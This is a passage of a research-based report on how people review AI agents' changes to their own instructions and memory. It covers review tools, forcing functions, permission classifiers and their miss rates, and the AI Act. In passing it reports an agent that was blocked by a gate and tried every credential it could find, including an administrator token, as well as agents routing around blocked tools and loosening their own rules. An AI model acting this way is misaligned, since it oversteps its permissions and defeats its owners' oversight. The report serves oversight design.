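For instruction changes, the digest should cover the current rule file as well as the edit, because other rules can alter what the edit does. In the lecture's example, an approval expires after 15 minutes, which limits how much can change between approval and use. A proposal may wait in an inbox for days, so the program should also prepare a new diff if the file changes before the reviewer opens the proposal.

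This design is taught but has not been tested, although parts of it are easy to verify. EvoAgent's automated tests already cover a similar guarantee, that the stored proposal is what takes effect. Such a guarantee is only as useful as what the reviewer is shown. If the reviewer reads a three-line summary but the digest covers the full text, the program will apply edits that the reviewer never saw.

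## Do structured review steps and added effort keep people judging?

Structured review steps can get people to look at an agent's instructions more often and know their contents better. Making people think before they accept an AI's suggestion can also reduce mistakes, but the effect is modest and later experiments have not reliably found it. The fullest trial of structured steps, in *MemoSync* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), did not test whether people reject harmful changes.

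### Developers who rarely read their agents' memory

Zhang and colleagues first interviewed 12 developers who regularly used coding agents on several projects, and went through their logs and rule files with them. Eleven rarely looked at individual memory entries, and ten checked the memory only when the agent's output was wrong. One opened an agent's memory list during the interview and found over a thousand lines, many of them details of how the agent had carried out past tasks.

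The developers were little better at reviewing rule files. As the files grew, 11 of the developers rarely read them in full and could not confirm which rules the agent followed. Ten had copied such files into new projects with little revision, which often led to unexpected behaviour. Seven had asked the agent to repeat what it remembered, but this gave them only the agent's own account.

Yet all 12 wanted the agent to ask for confirmation before writing to memory. They may have been right, but people who seldom read their agent's memory might not read the confirmation requests either.

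### How MemoSync asks for approval

MemoSync is a program that adds review steps to each request a developer makes. If a developer asks the agent to add a second payment service to an online shop, for example, MemoSync can show three kinds of proposals before the agent starts.

It begins with new memories drawn from the conversation, each with a suggested scope: the current session, the project or all of the developer's work. For example, "All amounts in this project settle in USD" applies to the project, and the address of a temporary test server only to the session. The developer can edit an entry, change its scope, accept it or dismiss it.

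MemoSync next presents memories from other projects that might help. For each one, it shows the original entry, a general version without the old project's details, and a version rewritten for the new project. Finally, it lists existing entries that conflict, repeat each other or look out of date. For example, if one entry requires prices in whole cents and another in decimal dollars, the developer chooses which to keep. MemoSync makes only the changes the developer approves.

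The developer then sees which memories the agent plans to use for this request and how it expects to use each one, and can remove some or add others. While the agent works, it cites in its reply the memories it is acting on, and the developer can press a button to stop it. In one example, the agent cites a rule against trusting order totals sent by the customer's browser while it is reading the total from the browser. The developer stops it and writes a correction.

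Afterwards, an audit reports whether each memory shaped the result, was violated, did not apply or had no visible effect. In the same example, the agent enters 12.5 for a $12.50 order, although the rule requires whole cents, or 1250. The audit can catch this even if the agent never cited the rule, and the developer can then make the rule compulsory for the next request.

The audit compares the agent's actions with the instructions in its memory, so it won't reveal that an approved rule is bad. If the developer had approved "Run the tests when time allows", an agent that skipped the tests could pass the audit.

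### A trial with 132 people

Zhang and colleagues recruited 136 people with experience of AI coding tools through Prolific, and excluded four who failed attention checks or didn't validly complete every session. The remaining 132 each spent about two hours working with an agent on two rental websites, one for apartments and one for cars. The agent was the same for everyone except for its memory, which differed between three equal groups. One group had MemoSync. Another had automatic memory, which the agent updated without asking and which participants saw as a summary. The third had a text file that both they and the agent could edit.

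After each of four sessions, participants saw every stored entry. They rated from 1 to 5 how closely each entry matched what they wanted the agent to store, and how completely and accurately they believed the agent remembered it. The researchers converted these ratings to percentages.

| Average | MemoSync | Automatic memory | Shared text file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match between stored and wanted content | 88.0% | 77.6% | 66.2% |
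| Accuracy of beliefs about stored content | 93.6% | 87.1% | 76.2% |
| Task score | 59.8% | 47.7% | 51.1% |
| Times a participant inspected the memory | 70.3 | 7.3 | 8.7 |
| Times a participant approved or changed something | 25.3 | under 1 | under 1 |

Participants with MemoSync inspected the memory eight to ten times as often as the others, but they didn't report a higher workload or take detectably longer. Statistical tests ruled out a workload difference larger than medium-sized. SemanticCommit users also did more of the work themselves and reported no significant increase in effort.

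The action counts are weaker evidence of judgment than they seem. MemoSync keeps presenting proposals to approve, and each approval counts as an action whether or not the person has read the proposal, so some of the increase follows directly from the design.

Participants' estimates of whether the agent had applied each entry are better evidence that they took in what they saw. A language model checked the finished code and rated the same thing on the same five-point scale. Its ratings differed from the participants' by an average of 0.19 points with MemoSync, 0.42 with automatic memory and 0.38 with the text file. The audit had given MemoSync's users much of this information, but they evidently absorbed it.

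It's harder to say why their websites scored higher. MemoSync selects memories for each request, adapts old ones and checks the result, all of which could help even if the user approved everything without reading it. Its advantage already appeared in the first session. To isolate the value of human review, researchers would have to compare MemoSync with a version that automatically accepts its own proposals.

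### Knowing what is stored and being able to change it

Zhang and colleagues also asked why memory matched people's wishes better with MemoSync. They used a mediation analysis, which divides the difference between two groups into parts that pass through intermediate factors and a remainder. One factor was how accurately participants knew what the agent had stored. The other was "control accuracy", or how far the finished code reflected the memories participants wanted.

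The analysis counted an entry's scope as well as its content. In percentage points, the differences divide as follows:

| MemoSync compared with | Total difference | Through knowledge | Through control | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared text file | 24.3 | 20.2 | −0.7 | 4.8 |
| Automatic memory | 11.7 | 11.0 | −1.1 | 1.9 |

Only the parts of the effect that pass through knowledge are statistically distinguishable from zero. In this analysis, knowing what the agent stores mattered more than being able to change it. The people with the text file fit this explanation, because they could edit every line but knew its contents least well.

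The result is exploratory, and fragile for the comparison with automatic memory, where the plausible range of 0.01 to 21.5 points barely excludes zero. The study was also unlikely to detect any role for control, because control averaged about 90% or higher in all three groups.

A larger problem is that the measures of knowledge and matching come from the same questionnaire. Every entry on the list was in the agent's memory, so the correct answer about its content was always a 5. Someone who trusted the system and gave every entry a 5 on both questions would have scored 100% for content on both measures. Attention checks excluded people who didn't read the questions, but not people who tended to agree with everything. Some of the apparent link between knowledge and matching may therefore come from how people fill in questionnaires.

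### What the trial leaves unknown

The researchers planted no harmful changes in the trial, so they could not calculate a catch rate or a false alarm rate. Their measure of matching could also count a missed danger as a success. If a participant overlooked "when time allows", approved the rule and later rated it a 5, the entry would count as a perfect match.

MemoSync could raise the catch rate because its users see each proposal beside the entries it conflicts with. It could also lower the rate if users come to rely on its suggestions and stop looking at anything it doesn't show them. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the agent's choices shape what developers see, and want the agent to show which memories it left out and why.

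The benefit of choosing a scope is also uncertain. The stored scope matched the one the user wanted in 75.7% of cases with MemoSync and 57.8% with the text file, but MemoSync's lead over automatic memory was not statistically significant. At the start of the second project, when scope should matter most, automatic memory had a slightly higher average than MemoSync (69.7% against 68.0%). The two websites were so similar that carrying everything over caused few conflicts. Moving from a hobby project to a bank's payment system would be a harder test, and a rule with too wide a scope would do more harm there.

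### A week of ordinary work

Nine other developers used MemoSync on their own projects for a week. One left the agent working, went to write a paper, and returned to find that the audit had flagged a memory the agent hadn't followed. The developer said the mistake would previously have gone unnoticed. Another saw the agent cite the wrong memory and stopped it.

Several users wanted fewer confirmations. Two asked MemoSync to proceed directly when an instruction was simple. A third wanted it to save a stated preference about naming variables without asking again, and a fourth wanted it to fix the errors its audit found. These requests are reasonable where the user has already made the decision. But a system that skips confirmation for simple changes has to recognise which changes are simple, and a phrase like "when time allows" can look simple when it isn't.

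In the second half of the week, six of the nine let the agent work for longer stretches and spent a smaller share of their activity on its memory. Interviews suggest that they had come to trust it with more, perhaps rightly, but fading attention would produce the same pattern. Neither the two-hour trial nor this one-week study was long enough to show whether people keep examining proposals after the system stops being new.

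### Separate screens for separate decisions

*AgentClick* (Zhuang, Xing and Zhang, 2026) moves review from the command line, where proposals appear among the agent's logs and reasoning, to a web page with different screens for emails, plans, code, memory and records of the agent's steps. On the memory screen, users can see which entries the agent has loaded and review updates before the agent saves them. They can also edit the summary the agent writes when it shortens a long conversation.

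The code screen has features that would suit rule files too. A user can approve one part of a diff and ask for another to be rewritten, or open the whole file to see a change in context. Separate screens might also keep people from treating an instruction change like one more prompt to approve a command.

The only evaluation is three demonstrations by the developers, who describe them as illustrations rather than a controlled study. The developers added conditions to a plan for training an image classifier, changed the tone of an email, and approved another email from a phone. None of the demonstrations used the memory screen, so they provide no evidence about how well people review instruction changes with it.

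AgentClick's review step is also less secure than one that the program enforces, because the agent learns from a skill when and how to submit proposals. Agents don't always follow written instructions, and some can edit their own skills.

The review can also create new instructions. In the email demonstration, the user asked for emoji and a lighter style in one paragraph, and the agent wrote its next email in that style too. AgentClick can save the reason for an edit to a memory file for later sessions. A comment meant for one email could therefore become a standing rule, and the user should have a chance to review that rule too.

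### Making people think before they accept

A review step can also demand mental effort by using what psychologists call a cognitive forcing function, a device that interrupts quick, habitual judgments. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three of these with 199 online workers. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI made suggestions, a quarter of which were wrong.

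In two ordinary designs, the suggestion and an explanation appeared at once. The three forcing designs made people decide first and then see the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to request it. When the AI was wrong, participants picked an ingredient to remove as follows:

| | No AI | Ordinary designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient | 49% | 8% | 27% |
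| Followed the AI's wrong choice | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing recovered a little under half of the accuracy that people lost by seeing a wrong suggestion, but they still did worse than people without AI. When the researchers counted both choices, the ingredient and its replacement, forcing reduced how often people followed the AI only from 30% to 26%, which could be chance. Across all the questions, including those where the AI was right, forcing made no detectable difference to accuracy.

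The drawbacks of the forcing designs were mostly in how people felt about them. People rated these designs as more complex, and those who liked or trusted a system more tended to do worse when its suggestion was wrong. Riva, quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, expects professionals making high-stakes decisions to tolerate such friction better than consumers, who tend to abandon demanding systems.

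Buçinca and colleagues also compared people who enjoy effortful thinking with people who don't. Forcing helped both groups pick the right ingredient when the AI was wrong. But only the people who enjoy effortful thinking showed a clear improvement in getting both choices right, from 2% to 11%. The study took about 15 minutes, so it doesn't show whether the benefit lasts once people are used to the extra step.

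A later experiment is closer to reviewing instructions, because the participants judged written plans. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with an AI's plan and draft. Three of the five contained an error, such as one that could come from misreading the task. Before judging the work, one group answered questions about the plan's assumptions, a second considered what would happen if a key step were different, a third did both, and a fourth got no questions.

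People who got questions about assumptions accepted flawed work least often, and people who got questions about alternatives accepted it most often. According to the abstract, the questions about assumptions reduced overreliance, but neither group differed significantly from people who got no questions. After adjustment for differences between participants and tasks, the questions about assumptions were associated with less accurate judgments than no questions. Participants found the questions about alternatives more helpful, so their opinions were a poor guide to which design worked.

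A well-timed notice may help more than requiring extra effort. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports an experiment in which 150 people planned a trip and a work presentation with a chatbot that used flattery and similar tactics to steer them. They followed its steering 71.7% of the time without help and 53.7% of the time when a separate monitor displayed a notice at the moment of steering. Also requiring a written response brought no detectable further benefit, although the groups of 30 people were too small to reveal a minor one.

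For an instruction change, the equivalent would be a short notice, such as "This makes a required check optional", shown beside the relevant words. The drop in the experiment was in decisions that followed an attempt to steer people, so it doesn't show whether notices would also make reviewers reject sound changes. Participants who saw the notice also didn't report noticing more manipulation. The researchers warn that such a monitor is itself a form of persuasion and needs independent checks.

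### Warnings that resist habituation

Review steps that require thought don't help if the reviewer no longer notices the request. Polymorphic warnings, which change their appearance each time, are meant to prevent this. Anderson and colleagues found that people habituated to them less than to ordinary warnings, as measured by brain scans and, in another experiment, by mouse movements.

Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning out security warnings*, tracked habituation over five days by counting how often people's eyes settled on warnings. When the warnings' appearance kept changing, the count still fell, but about a third more slowly with each repetition on the same day and about a fifth more slowly from one day to the next.

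The effect carried over to decisions in the same team's experiment with students' phones. Students who saw changing permission screens still rejected risky apps at a high rate after three weeks, which is longer than most of the other experiments on added effort lasted. BYU Marriott School of Business' *Paying Attention to Notifications* (2018) reports an overall benefit of 20 percent but doesn't make clear whether this means percentage points.

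Changing a warning's appearance adds almost no work for the user, but designers have to create the variants, and they seem to have had little interest in doing so. *APOLLO* (2024), which describes a tool for detecting fraudulent emails, reports that its developers knew of no browser or email program whose phishing warnings change their appearance.

This remedy solves only part of the problem for instruction changes. The students knew which four permissions to reject, so they only had to notice them. A reviewer who notices the phrase "when time allows" still has to work out what it permits the agent to do.

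Another approach is to make the reviewer do something with the key text. Before approving the refund agent's new rules, for instance, the owner might have to type the new limit for a small refund. This would make it hard to miss that $50 had become $500, but it wouldn't draw attention to the receipt rule, which changed in effect but not in wording. A person can also copy a number without thinking, and the written responses in *AI Watchdog* are a reason not to assume that more typing means more thought.

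### Delays, checklists and second reviewers

The 30-second wait that Buçinca and colleagues tested did about as well as their other two designs, with no significant differences among the three. But participants waited before they saw the AI's suggestion, so they could look at the meal and form their own opinion first. If a program shows the agent's proposal and then disables the "approve" button for 30 seconds, people have time to think but no reason to do so independently.

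A closer equivalent would first show the reviewer the problem that prompted the change and ask what they would do about it. The owner of the refund agent could read the customer's complaint and decide whether the rules need changing before seeing the agent's rewrite. This would suit rare changes to important rules. At 30 seconds each, ten proposals a week would take five minutes, while 300 command prompts would take two and a half hours.

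Checklists are another kind of forcing function. Buçinca and colleagues cite medical studies in which forcing functions used at the moment of decision improved diagnoses more than teaching doctors about bias did. A checklist for instruction changes could have reviewers check whether an edit loosens a requirement, changes a number or extends a rule to more projects.

People can tick boxes by habit too, so questions with a checkable answer are safer. A program or colleague can verify the answer to "Which other rules use this definition?" but not to "Have you considered the effects?" Even so, Ghosh and colleagues included a deliberately wrong option in their questions about assumptions, and the questions still weren't clearly better than none. A team that introduces a checklist should therefore measure its effect.

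A second reviewer helps most when the two people miss different things. If each catches a share c of harmful proposals independently, and either can reject a proposal, together they catch:

1 − (1 − c)²

Two reviewers who each catch 60% would catch 84% between them, but two who each catch 13.6%, like Anthropic's testers, would catch only about 25%. If each reviewer wrongly rejects 6% of sound proposals, the pair would reject nearly 12%. The second reading also takes as long as the first.

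In practice the gain is likely to be smaller, and Skitka's two-person crews gained nothing. Both reviewers may overlook the same subtle wording, and each may look less carefully, expecting the other to catch any problem. Hiding the first reviewer's verdict until the second has decided would at least keep the second from copying it. The second reviewer should ideally know the work the rule governs and have no personal interest in making the agent faster or less demanding.

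### Planted tests, as in airport screening

Harmful proposals remain rare under all of these measures. Airport security has the same difficulty, since almost every bag is harmless. Screening systems therefore insert images of weapons into some X-rays of passengers' bags, and operators learn afterwards that the weapon was a test. These tests measure operators' performance and give them something to find.

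Planted tests can make bad proposals much less rare for little extra work. Suppose one in 100 of an agent's real proposals is harmful. If one in 20 of the proposals that a reviewer sees is a planted test, about 6% of the proposals are bad instead of 1%, and the reviewer checks only about 5% more of them.

Immediate feedback may matter as much as the higher number of bad proposals. A reviewer who approves an ordinary harmful change may not find out for months, if ever, but one who approves a planted change can be told within seconds. This feedback may be why the programmers in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues improved.

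Planted changes are harder to prepare than pictures of weapons, because whether a rule is harmful depends on the other rules and on what the agent does. Someone who knows the work has to write convincing examples and replace them before reviewers learn to recognise them. The examples should include subtle edits, such as a redefined term or a lost exception, because reviewers who practise only on obvious dangers may learn to look only for those.

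Planted tests make most sense for a team that reviews many changes. If one in 20 proposals is a test, a person who gets two proposals a month would see a test only about once a year, which is probably too seldom to keep anyone alert. Frequent tests could make reviewers suspicious of everything, so a team should track the false alarm rate as well as the catch rate. To find out whether the tests keep reviewers attentive, the team could vary how many each reviewer gets and compare both rates over several months.

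## Which changes should go to a person at all?

A person should review the changes that could do the most damage before anyone notices, and any change to the rules about what gets reviewed. Automatic checks or later review can handle most of the others. This advice is based on arithmetic and on studies of individual agent actions, because researchers have not yet compared ways of deciding which instruction changes go to a person.

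### Three positions

The case for having a person approve every change is that people know things the program doesn't. Only the refund agent's owner, for example, knows whether the shop wants to be more generous this season. In their survey of 21 agent systems, Wang and colleagues argue that a request often leaves out the context needed to judge whether an action is acceptable, and that no model can supply information nobody gave it. They add that text that tricks an agent may also trick a model that checks it.

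The main objection to human review is fatigue, so Wang and colleagues want automatic checks to filter out the clear cases and people to judge the rest. The weakness is that if the checks approve a harmful change, nobody sees it.

A program can also apply changes immediately and let people review them later, as Claude Code's auto memory does. The reviewer can then judge what the agent did instead of guessing what it will do. The reviewer can also restore the old text, but the agent follows the new text in the meantime.

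### When a review is worth its cost

A review pays for itself when

p × c × L > k

where p is the chance that the change is harmful, c is the reviewer's catch rate, L is the loss that catching it prevents, and k is the cost of the review.

Suppose 2% of the refund agent's proposals about payment rules are harmful, the owner catches half of those, and each one that gets through costs the shop $2,000. A review then saves 0.02 × 0.5 × $2,000 = $20 on average. If it takes five minutes of the owner's time, worth $5, it is worth doing. For a note about the tone of emails, where a mistake costs perhaps $20, the same review saves only 20 cents on average. At these rates, a review breaks even when a harmful change would cost $500.

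False alarms reduce the benefit. If the owner also rejects 6% of sound payment changes, each worth $30 to the shop, the $20 falls by about $1.76.

Each extra request may also lower the catch rate for all the others. Suppose the owner reviews ten payment changes a week, which prevents $200 of losses, and then starts reviewing 40 notes about tone as well. If the catch rate drops from 50% to 40%, the payment reviews prevent $160 of losses and the tone reviews prevent $6.40. The owner does five times as many reviews and prevents $33.60 less in losses. The drop from 50% to 40% is invented, but Anthropic's testers caught far fewer planted commands late in a session than early on.

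It is hard to estimate p and L for a change that nobody has examined. A team can send a random sample of automatically approved changes to a person to see what the checks miss. Even if the person overlooks nothing and finds no harmful changes in a sample of 60, the true rate of harmful changes could still be about 5%. Most teams will therefore have to route changes by type, using rough guesses about which types are dangerous.

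### How Claude Code divides the work

As Anthropic describes it, Claude Code's auto mode combines all three approaches. The agent can read and search files without approval. It can also edit files inside the project folder without approval, because the user can review those edits later through version control. Shell commands, web requests, edits to files outside that folder and most other actions go to a classifier.

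The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations because a persuasive one could lead to a wrong decision. More than twenty default block rules cover actions such as deleting cloud storage in bulk and changing the agent's own permission settings. The classifier's decision also depends on what the user has authorised. For example, "Clean up my branches" doesn't count as permission to delete a whole batch of them.

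After a block, the agent usually looks for a safer method or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the program returns to manual approval, or stops if it has no screen on which to ask. The classifier should never approve sending private code or passwords to an outside service, so a user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Organisations can add other actions that the classifier should always refuse. Auto mode also ignores any permission rule so broad that it would let arbitrary commands skip the classifier.

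According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode is now the default for interactive sessions on every plan. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

By Anthropic's description, an edit to a CLAUDE.md file inside the project would skip the classifier, unless some other safeguard covers it. Reviewing edits later works reasonably well for unreleased code. But a rule file can affect the agent's next session, which may start before anyone reviews the edit.

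### Ambiguous requests and hidden effects

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode independently in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. They built AmPermBench, a set of 128 requests about running software systems. Each request made the user's aim clear but left open which things the agent should touch, how much it could affect or how risky the work was. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and the researchers compared the outcome of each with a reference answer about what the user had authorised.

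Auto mode let through 81% of the actions it should have stopped (95% interval: 74% to 87%). One reason is that 93 of the 253 actions were edits inside the project, which the classifier does not check. The miss rate was highest in cleanup tasks, at 93%. When the usual command-line tool was unavailable, agents edited the files that recorded the system's state, which had much the same effect as using the tool.

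Even on the 160 actions it did see, the classifier did no better than chance. It blocked about 30% of those it should have blocked and 32% of those it should have allowed. Ji and colleagues note that this doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17% miss rate, because they chose deliberately ambiguous requests. They ran the test by April 2026, and Anthropic has strengthened the classifier since then.

Anthropic's own account of the misses also supports asking the user when the doubt is about what they meant. In most of the misses it examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. The user knows what they meant, but they still have to notice that the question matters.

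A clear request can also cause trouble if the command does more than its name suggests. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes two cases in which auto mode allowed the command the user had asked for. In one, a deployment tool also overwrote a source file. In the other, a database update command also deleted three tables. The paper proposes running the command in an isolated copy first and giving the approver a short report of what changed. The typical report was 0.9 kilobytes, compared with 62.5 for the raw record, and the extra cost was about a fifth of a cent per task.

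Reports like these would also be useful for instruction changes. A program could produce a behavioural diff for every change to the refund agent's rules and send the change to the owner if the diff showed any difference in payments or approvals. A harmless-looking phrase that changed those decisions would then be less likely to go unreviewed.

### Rules that users write in advance

Users can decide when they should be asked, rather than leaving that to a model. Fourteen of the 21 systems that Wang and colleagues surveyed let users write rules in advance. This should save attention, since users can make one careful decision instead of many hurried ones.

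Yan tested the idea in the experiment that simulated a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 35 people in the group with standing rules chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| | Approved every action | A model passed routine actions | Wrote standing rules |
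|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Blocked actions that went too far | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Average number of prompts | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent deciding | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

People who wrote rules were the least protected. After adjustment, they blocked 20 percentage points less than people who approved every action, with an interval of 8 to 32 points. Their gap with the middle group was no longer statistically significant once Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Their time includes writing the rules, and the time they saved compared with approving every action was small enough that it could be due to chance.

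Of the 140 rules, 114 were "ask", which left the decision for later. Another 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". Of the 148 excessive actions that went through, participants approved 133 when asked, and "allow" rules let through the other 15. Before the simulated day, participants had said "never" to 56 of the excessive actions that the program later asked them about, but they then approved 24 of those 56.

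Some of this caution was reasonable, because a category like spending included both necessary and unnecessary actions. The "never" rules blocked 31 excessive actions but also 11 necessary ones. But this doesn't explain why 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask" for private information, where a "never" rule would have blocked only excessive actions.

Yan recruited some participants later and had all of them write rules, so the assignment wasn't fully random. The result was similar among the earlier recruits, although only 16 of them had written rules. The groups also differed in several ways at once, and nothing real was at stake, so the experiment doesn't show that writing rules makes people careless.

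For instruction changes, the equivalent of "ask" is a setting that sends every memory update to the user. A narrower rule, such as "the agent may never change refund limits", decides the outcome in advance and works best if a program can apply it exactly. Yan also tested a model that matched software tools to categories. Under simulated "never" rules, it failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have stopped.

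Some systems infer the rule from the user's habits instead. *Hedwig* (2026) presents a coding agent that asks less often when its user usually says yes. In a test with a simulated easy-going user, the agent stopped asking for approval of low-risk plans because the user's approval rate was 95%. But an inattentive user can have the same approval rate as a satisfied one, so this design could reduce review most for users who were already approving plans without checking them. Hedwig limits the damage by requiring review when there are signs of serious risk, such as changes to security-sensitive files, whatever the user's history.

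### Applying a change first and testing it afterwards

Costa (2025), in *Instruction-Level Weight Shaping*, describes an agent that changes its instructions without waiting for anyone. After each session, a model reviews the transcript and proposes typed edits, meaning edits in a fixed format that add, modify or delete an instruction, a user preference or a tool. The program applies them immediately and then tests them in use:

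1. It collects users' ratings, from one to five stars, over the next several sessions.
2. It keeps the edit if the average has risen by at least 0.05 stars and a statistical test gives a result that chance would produce at most 5% of the time.
3. If the edit fails, the model gets one attempt to repair it, and the program tests the repair in the same way.
4. If the repair fails too, the program restores the last good version.

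An administrator can also undo an accepted edit within a set period. The program passes these vetoes to the reviewing model so that it doesn't propose the same edits again.

Costa used a prototype for technical support at Adobe. In one session the agent attributed a memory problem to scheduled background jobs, and Costa pointed out that those jobs run in a different program. The agent added a rule about the difference and found the right cause straight away in a fresh session with the same problem. Over about 300 sessions the agent made 80 updates to its instructions. In the early phases Costa rolled back about a quarter of the suggested changes.

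Costa, the only user, reports resolving many more support tickets than before. This compares using the whole system with working without AI, so it doesn't show whether testing changes afterwards is better than approving them first.

The statistical test is also doubtful, because 80 updates in 300 sessions leave fewer than four sessions for each. If ratings typically vary by one star, reliably detecting an improvement of half a star takes about 50 sessions before the change and 50 after it. Many of the decisions in the prototype probably depended on Costa's own judgment.

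A harmful change can also raise ratings. Customers would probably give the refund agent more stars once it stopped asking for receipts. Costa acknowledges that noisy or manipulated ratings can mislead the system, but these ratings would be honest, and the shop would bear the harm. The test works better for changes where the rater experiences both the benefits and the harms, like the rule about background jobs.

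### What is different about instructions

The studies of commands and single actions leave out three features of instruction changes, and each makes it riskier to skip review.

**A change can affect which later changes get reviewed.** *Hedwig* compares the effects of two lines in a CLAUDE.md file, "ask before API-shape changes" and "proceed autonomously on routine backend edits". Replacing the first with the second does no harm by itself, but it could stop the agent from asking before it makes harmful edits later. A reviewer who judges the replacement only by its immediate effect will underestimate the harm it could lead to.

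**The harm may come much later.** The refund agent's new rules have no effect until someone asks for a refund of more than $50. If a program applies the change and watches for problems for a day, it may find none and make the change permanent before anyone makes such a request. The waiting period should therefore depend on how often the rule applies. For a rule about closing the accounts at the end of the year, even a month without problems is little evidence that the change is safe.

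**Restoring the old instructions doesn't undo what the agent did under the new ones.** Suppose the new rules lead to three improper $400 refunds a day and the owner notices after two weeks. By then the shop has lost $16,800. Restoring the old file takes a few seconds but doesn't bring the money back. The agent may also have written memory notes or skills based on the new rules, and these remain unless someone looks for them.

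For an instruction, L is roughly the harm per use multiplied by the number of uses before someone notices. Applying a change first and reviewing it later is therefore safest when each use does little harm, the effects are visible and the agent can't take irreversible steps. A note about a user's preferred writing style meets these conditions, but a payment rule doesn't.

### Sections the agent may not edit

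One way to limit these risks is to prevent the agent from editing some of its instructions. For production systems, Costa recommends letting agents edit only declared sections and allowing only certain patterns of change to sensitive policies, though the prototype didn't include this protection.

A program has to enforce the boundary, because the agent may not follow a written instruction to leave a section alone. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) tested four coding agents with written rules and with a gate, a program that refuses forbidden requests. The gate refused requests in 5 of 90 steps. With a neutral file and no gate, agents crossed a boundary in 4 of 60 runs. The gate refused one agent seven times as it tried to clear a calendar lock, and the agent tried every credential it could find, including an administrator's token from a backup file. The paper draws no conclusion from so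 few cases, but they show why protecting a section shouldn't depend on the agent's cooperation.

Claude Code protects part of its own routing in this way. According to the handbook, if a project's settings file is set to turn off permission checks, the session starts in manual mode instead. But if the file selects auto mode, the program ignores that choice and uses the built-in default instead of the user's own setting. That default is now auto mode, so an agent that edited the file could apparently move a user who had chosen manual approval into auto mode.

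However, protecting a rule's wording doesn't protect its meaning. If the shop protected the refund agent's rule about receipts but not the definition of a small refund, the agent could still raise the limit to $500. It could also get around the rule about managers by adding "Treat refunds to repeat customers as already approved" elsewhere in the file. A protected section should therefore include the definitions it depends on. For something as important as a payment limit, it is safer to have the payment software refuse large refunds without a manager's code, regardless of the agent's instructions.

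Too much protection is also harmful, because an outdated rule stays in force until a person fixes it. For most of the important rules, it is enough to let the agent propose changes and require a person to approve them. Changes to permissions, numerical thresholds and oversight rules are good candidates for mandatory review, because L is high and they are probably few. A program can detect many of them by looking for altered numbers, permission settings and words such as "approve". This search would find the line about repeat customers but miss "Pay repeat customers straight away", so a semantic or behavioural diff should back it up.

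User approval can't be the only safeguard for such changes. Feng and colleagues want users' rules to override any setting that lets an agent approve its own actions. They also warn that systems will have to detect and remove malicious rules, such as ones that disable an agent's built-in safeguards. By that reasoning, the system should reject some changes even if the user approves them.

### What European law requires

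The European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use (European Commission, *Article 14*, current text). The overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of a possible tendency to rely too much on its output, which the article calls automation bias. The oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

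The article applies only to high-risk systems, which, according to the National Law Review, include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. It would normally cover an agent that screens job applicants, but probably not an ordinary coding assistant or the refund agent. The article doesn't mention changes to an agent's instructions. But an overseer can hardly understand a high-risk agent's limits if the agent rewrites its rules without telling anyone, so compliance seems to require some control over such changes.

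These duties do not apply yet. They were due to begin in August 2026 for many systems, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed them. They will now begin on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

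Laws rarely name automation bias. This article does, but it only requires providers to enable overseers to stay aware of the bias, and it sets no standard for how well they must resist it. Skitka's students knew their computer aid could fail but still followed most of its wrong recommendations.

The policy scholar Ben Green criticizes such duties more broadly. He examined 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms, and argues that people are unable to do what the policies ask. He thinks the policies also make matters worse, because a human overseer makes a faulty system look acceptable and lets vendors and agencies avoid responsibility for its harms. Green would instead require institutions, before adopting an algorithm, to justify using it and show evidence that the planned oversight works.

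One reply is that oversight fails under particular conditions, and designers can change those conditions. According to *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), an overseer needs the power to affect the outcome, access to the relevant knowledge, enough self-control to act on it, and intentions that fit the role. The paper finds similar requirements in a draft of Article 14. A reviewer who can reject an instruction change but sees only a vague summary of it lacks the knowledge to judge it. A reviewer who gets the full diff after 200 other prompts may have both the power and the knowledge but lack the attention to use them.

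Another reply, from Wang and colleagues, is that removing people also removes the only source of some information about what the user wants. That is a good reason to ask people about their intentions, but a weaker reason to rely on them to spot a dangerous phrase, which is closer to the task that Green says they can't perform.

Green's argument concerns governments, whose decisions affect people who had no say in the review. Someone who approves a change to their own personal assistant bears most of the consequences, so there is less blame to shift. The concern applies again when an employee approves changes to an agent that deals with customers or job applicants. If the agent then treats someone unfairly, the company can produce a log showing that a person approved the rule. To show that the approval was more than a formality, the company would also need to know how often that person rejects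 bad changes.
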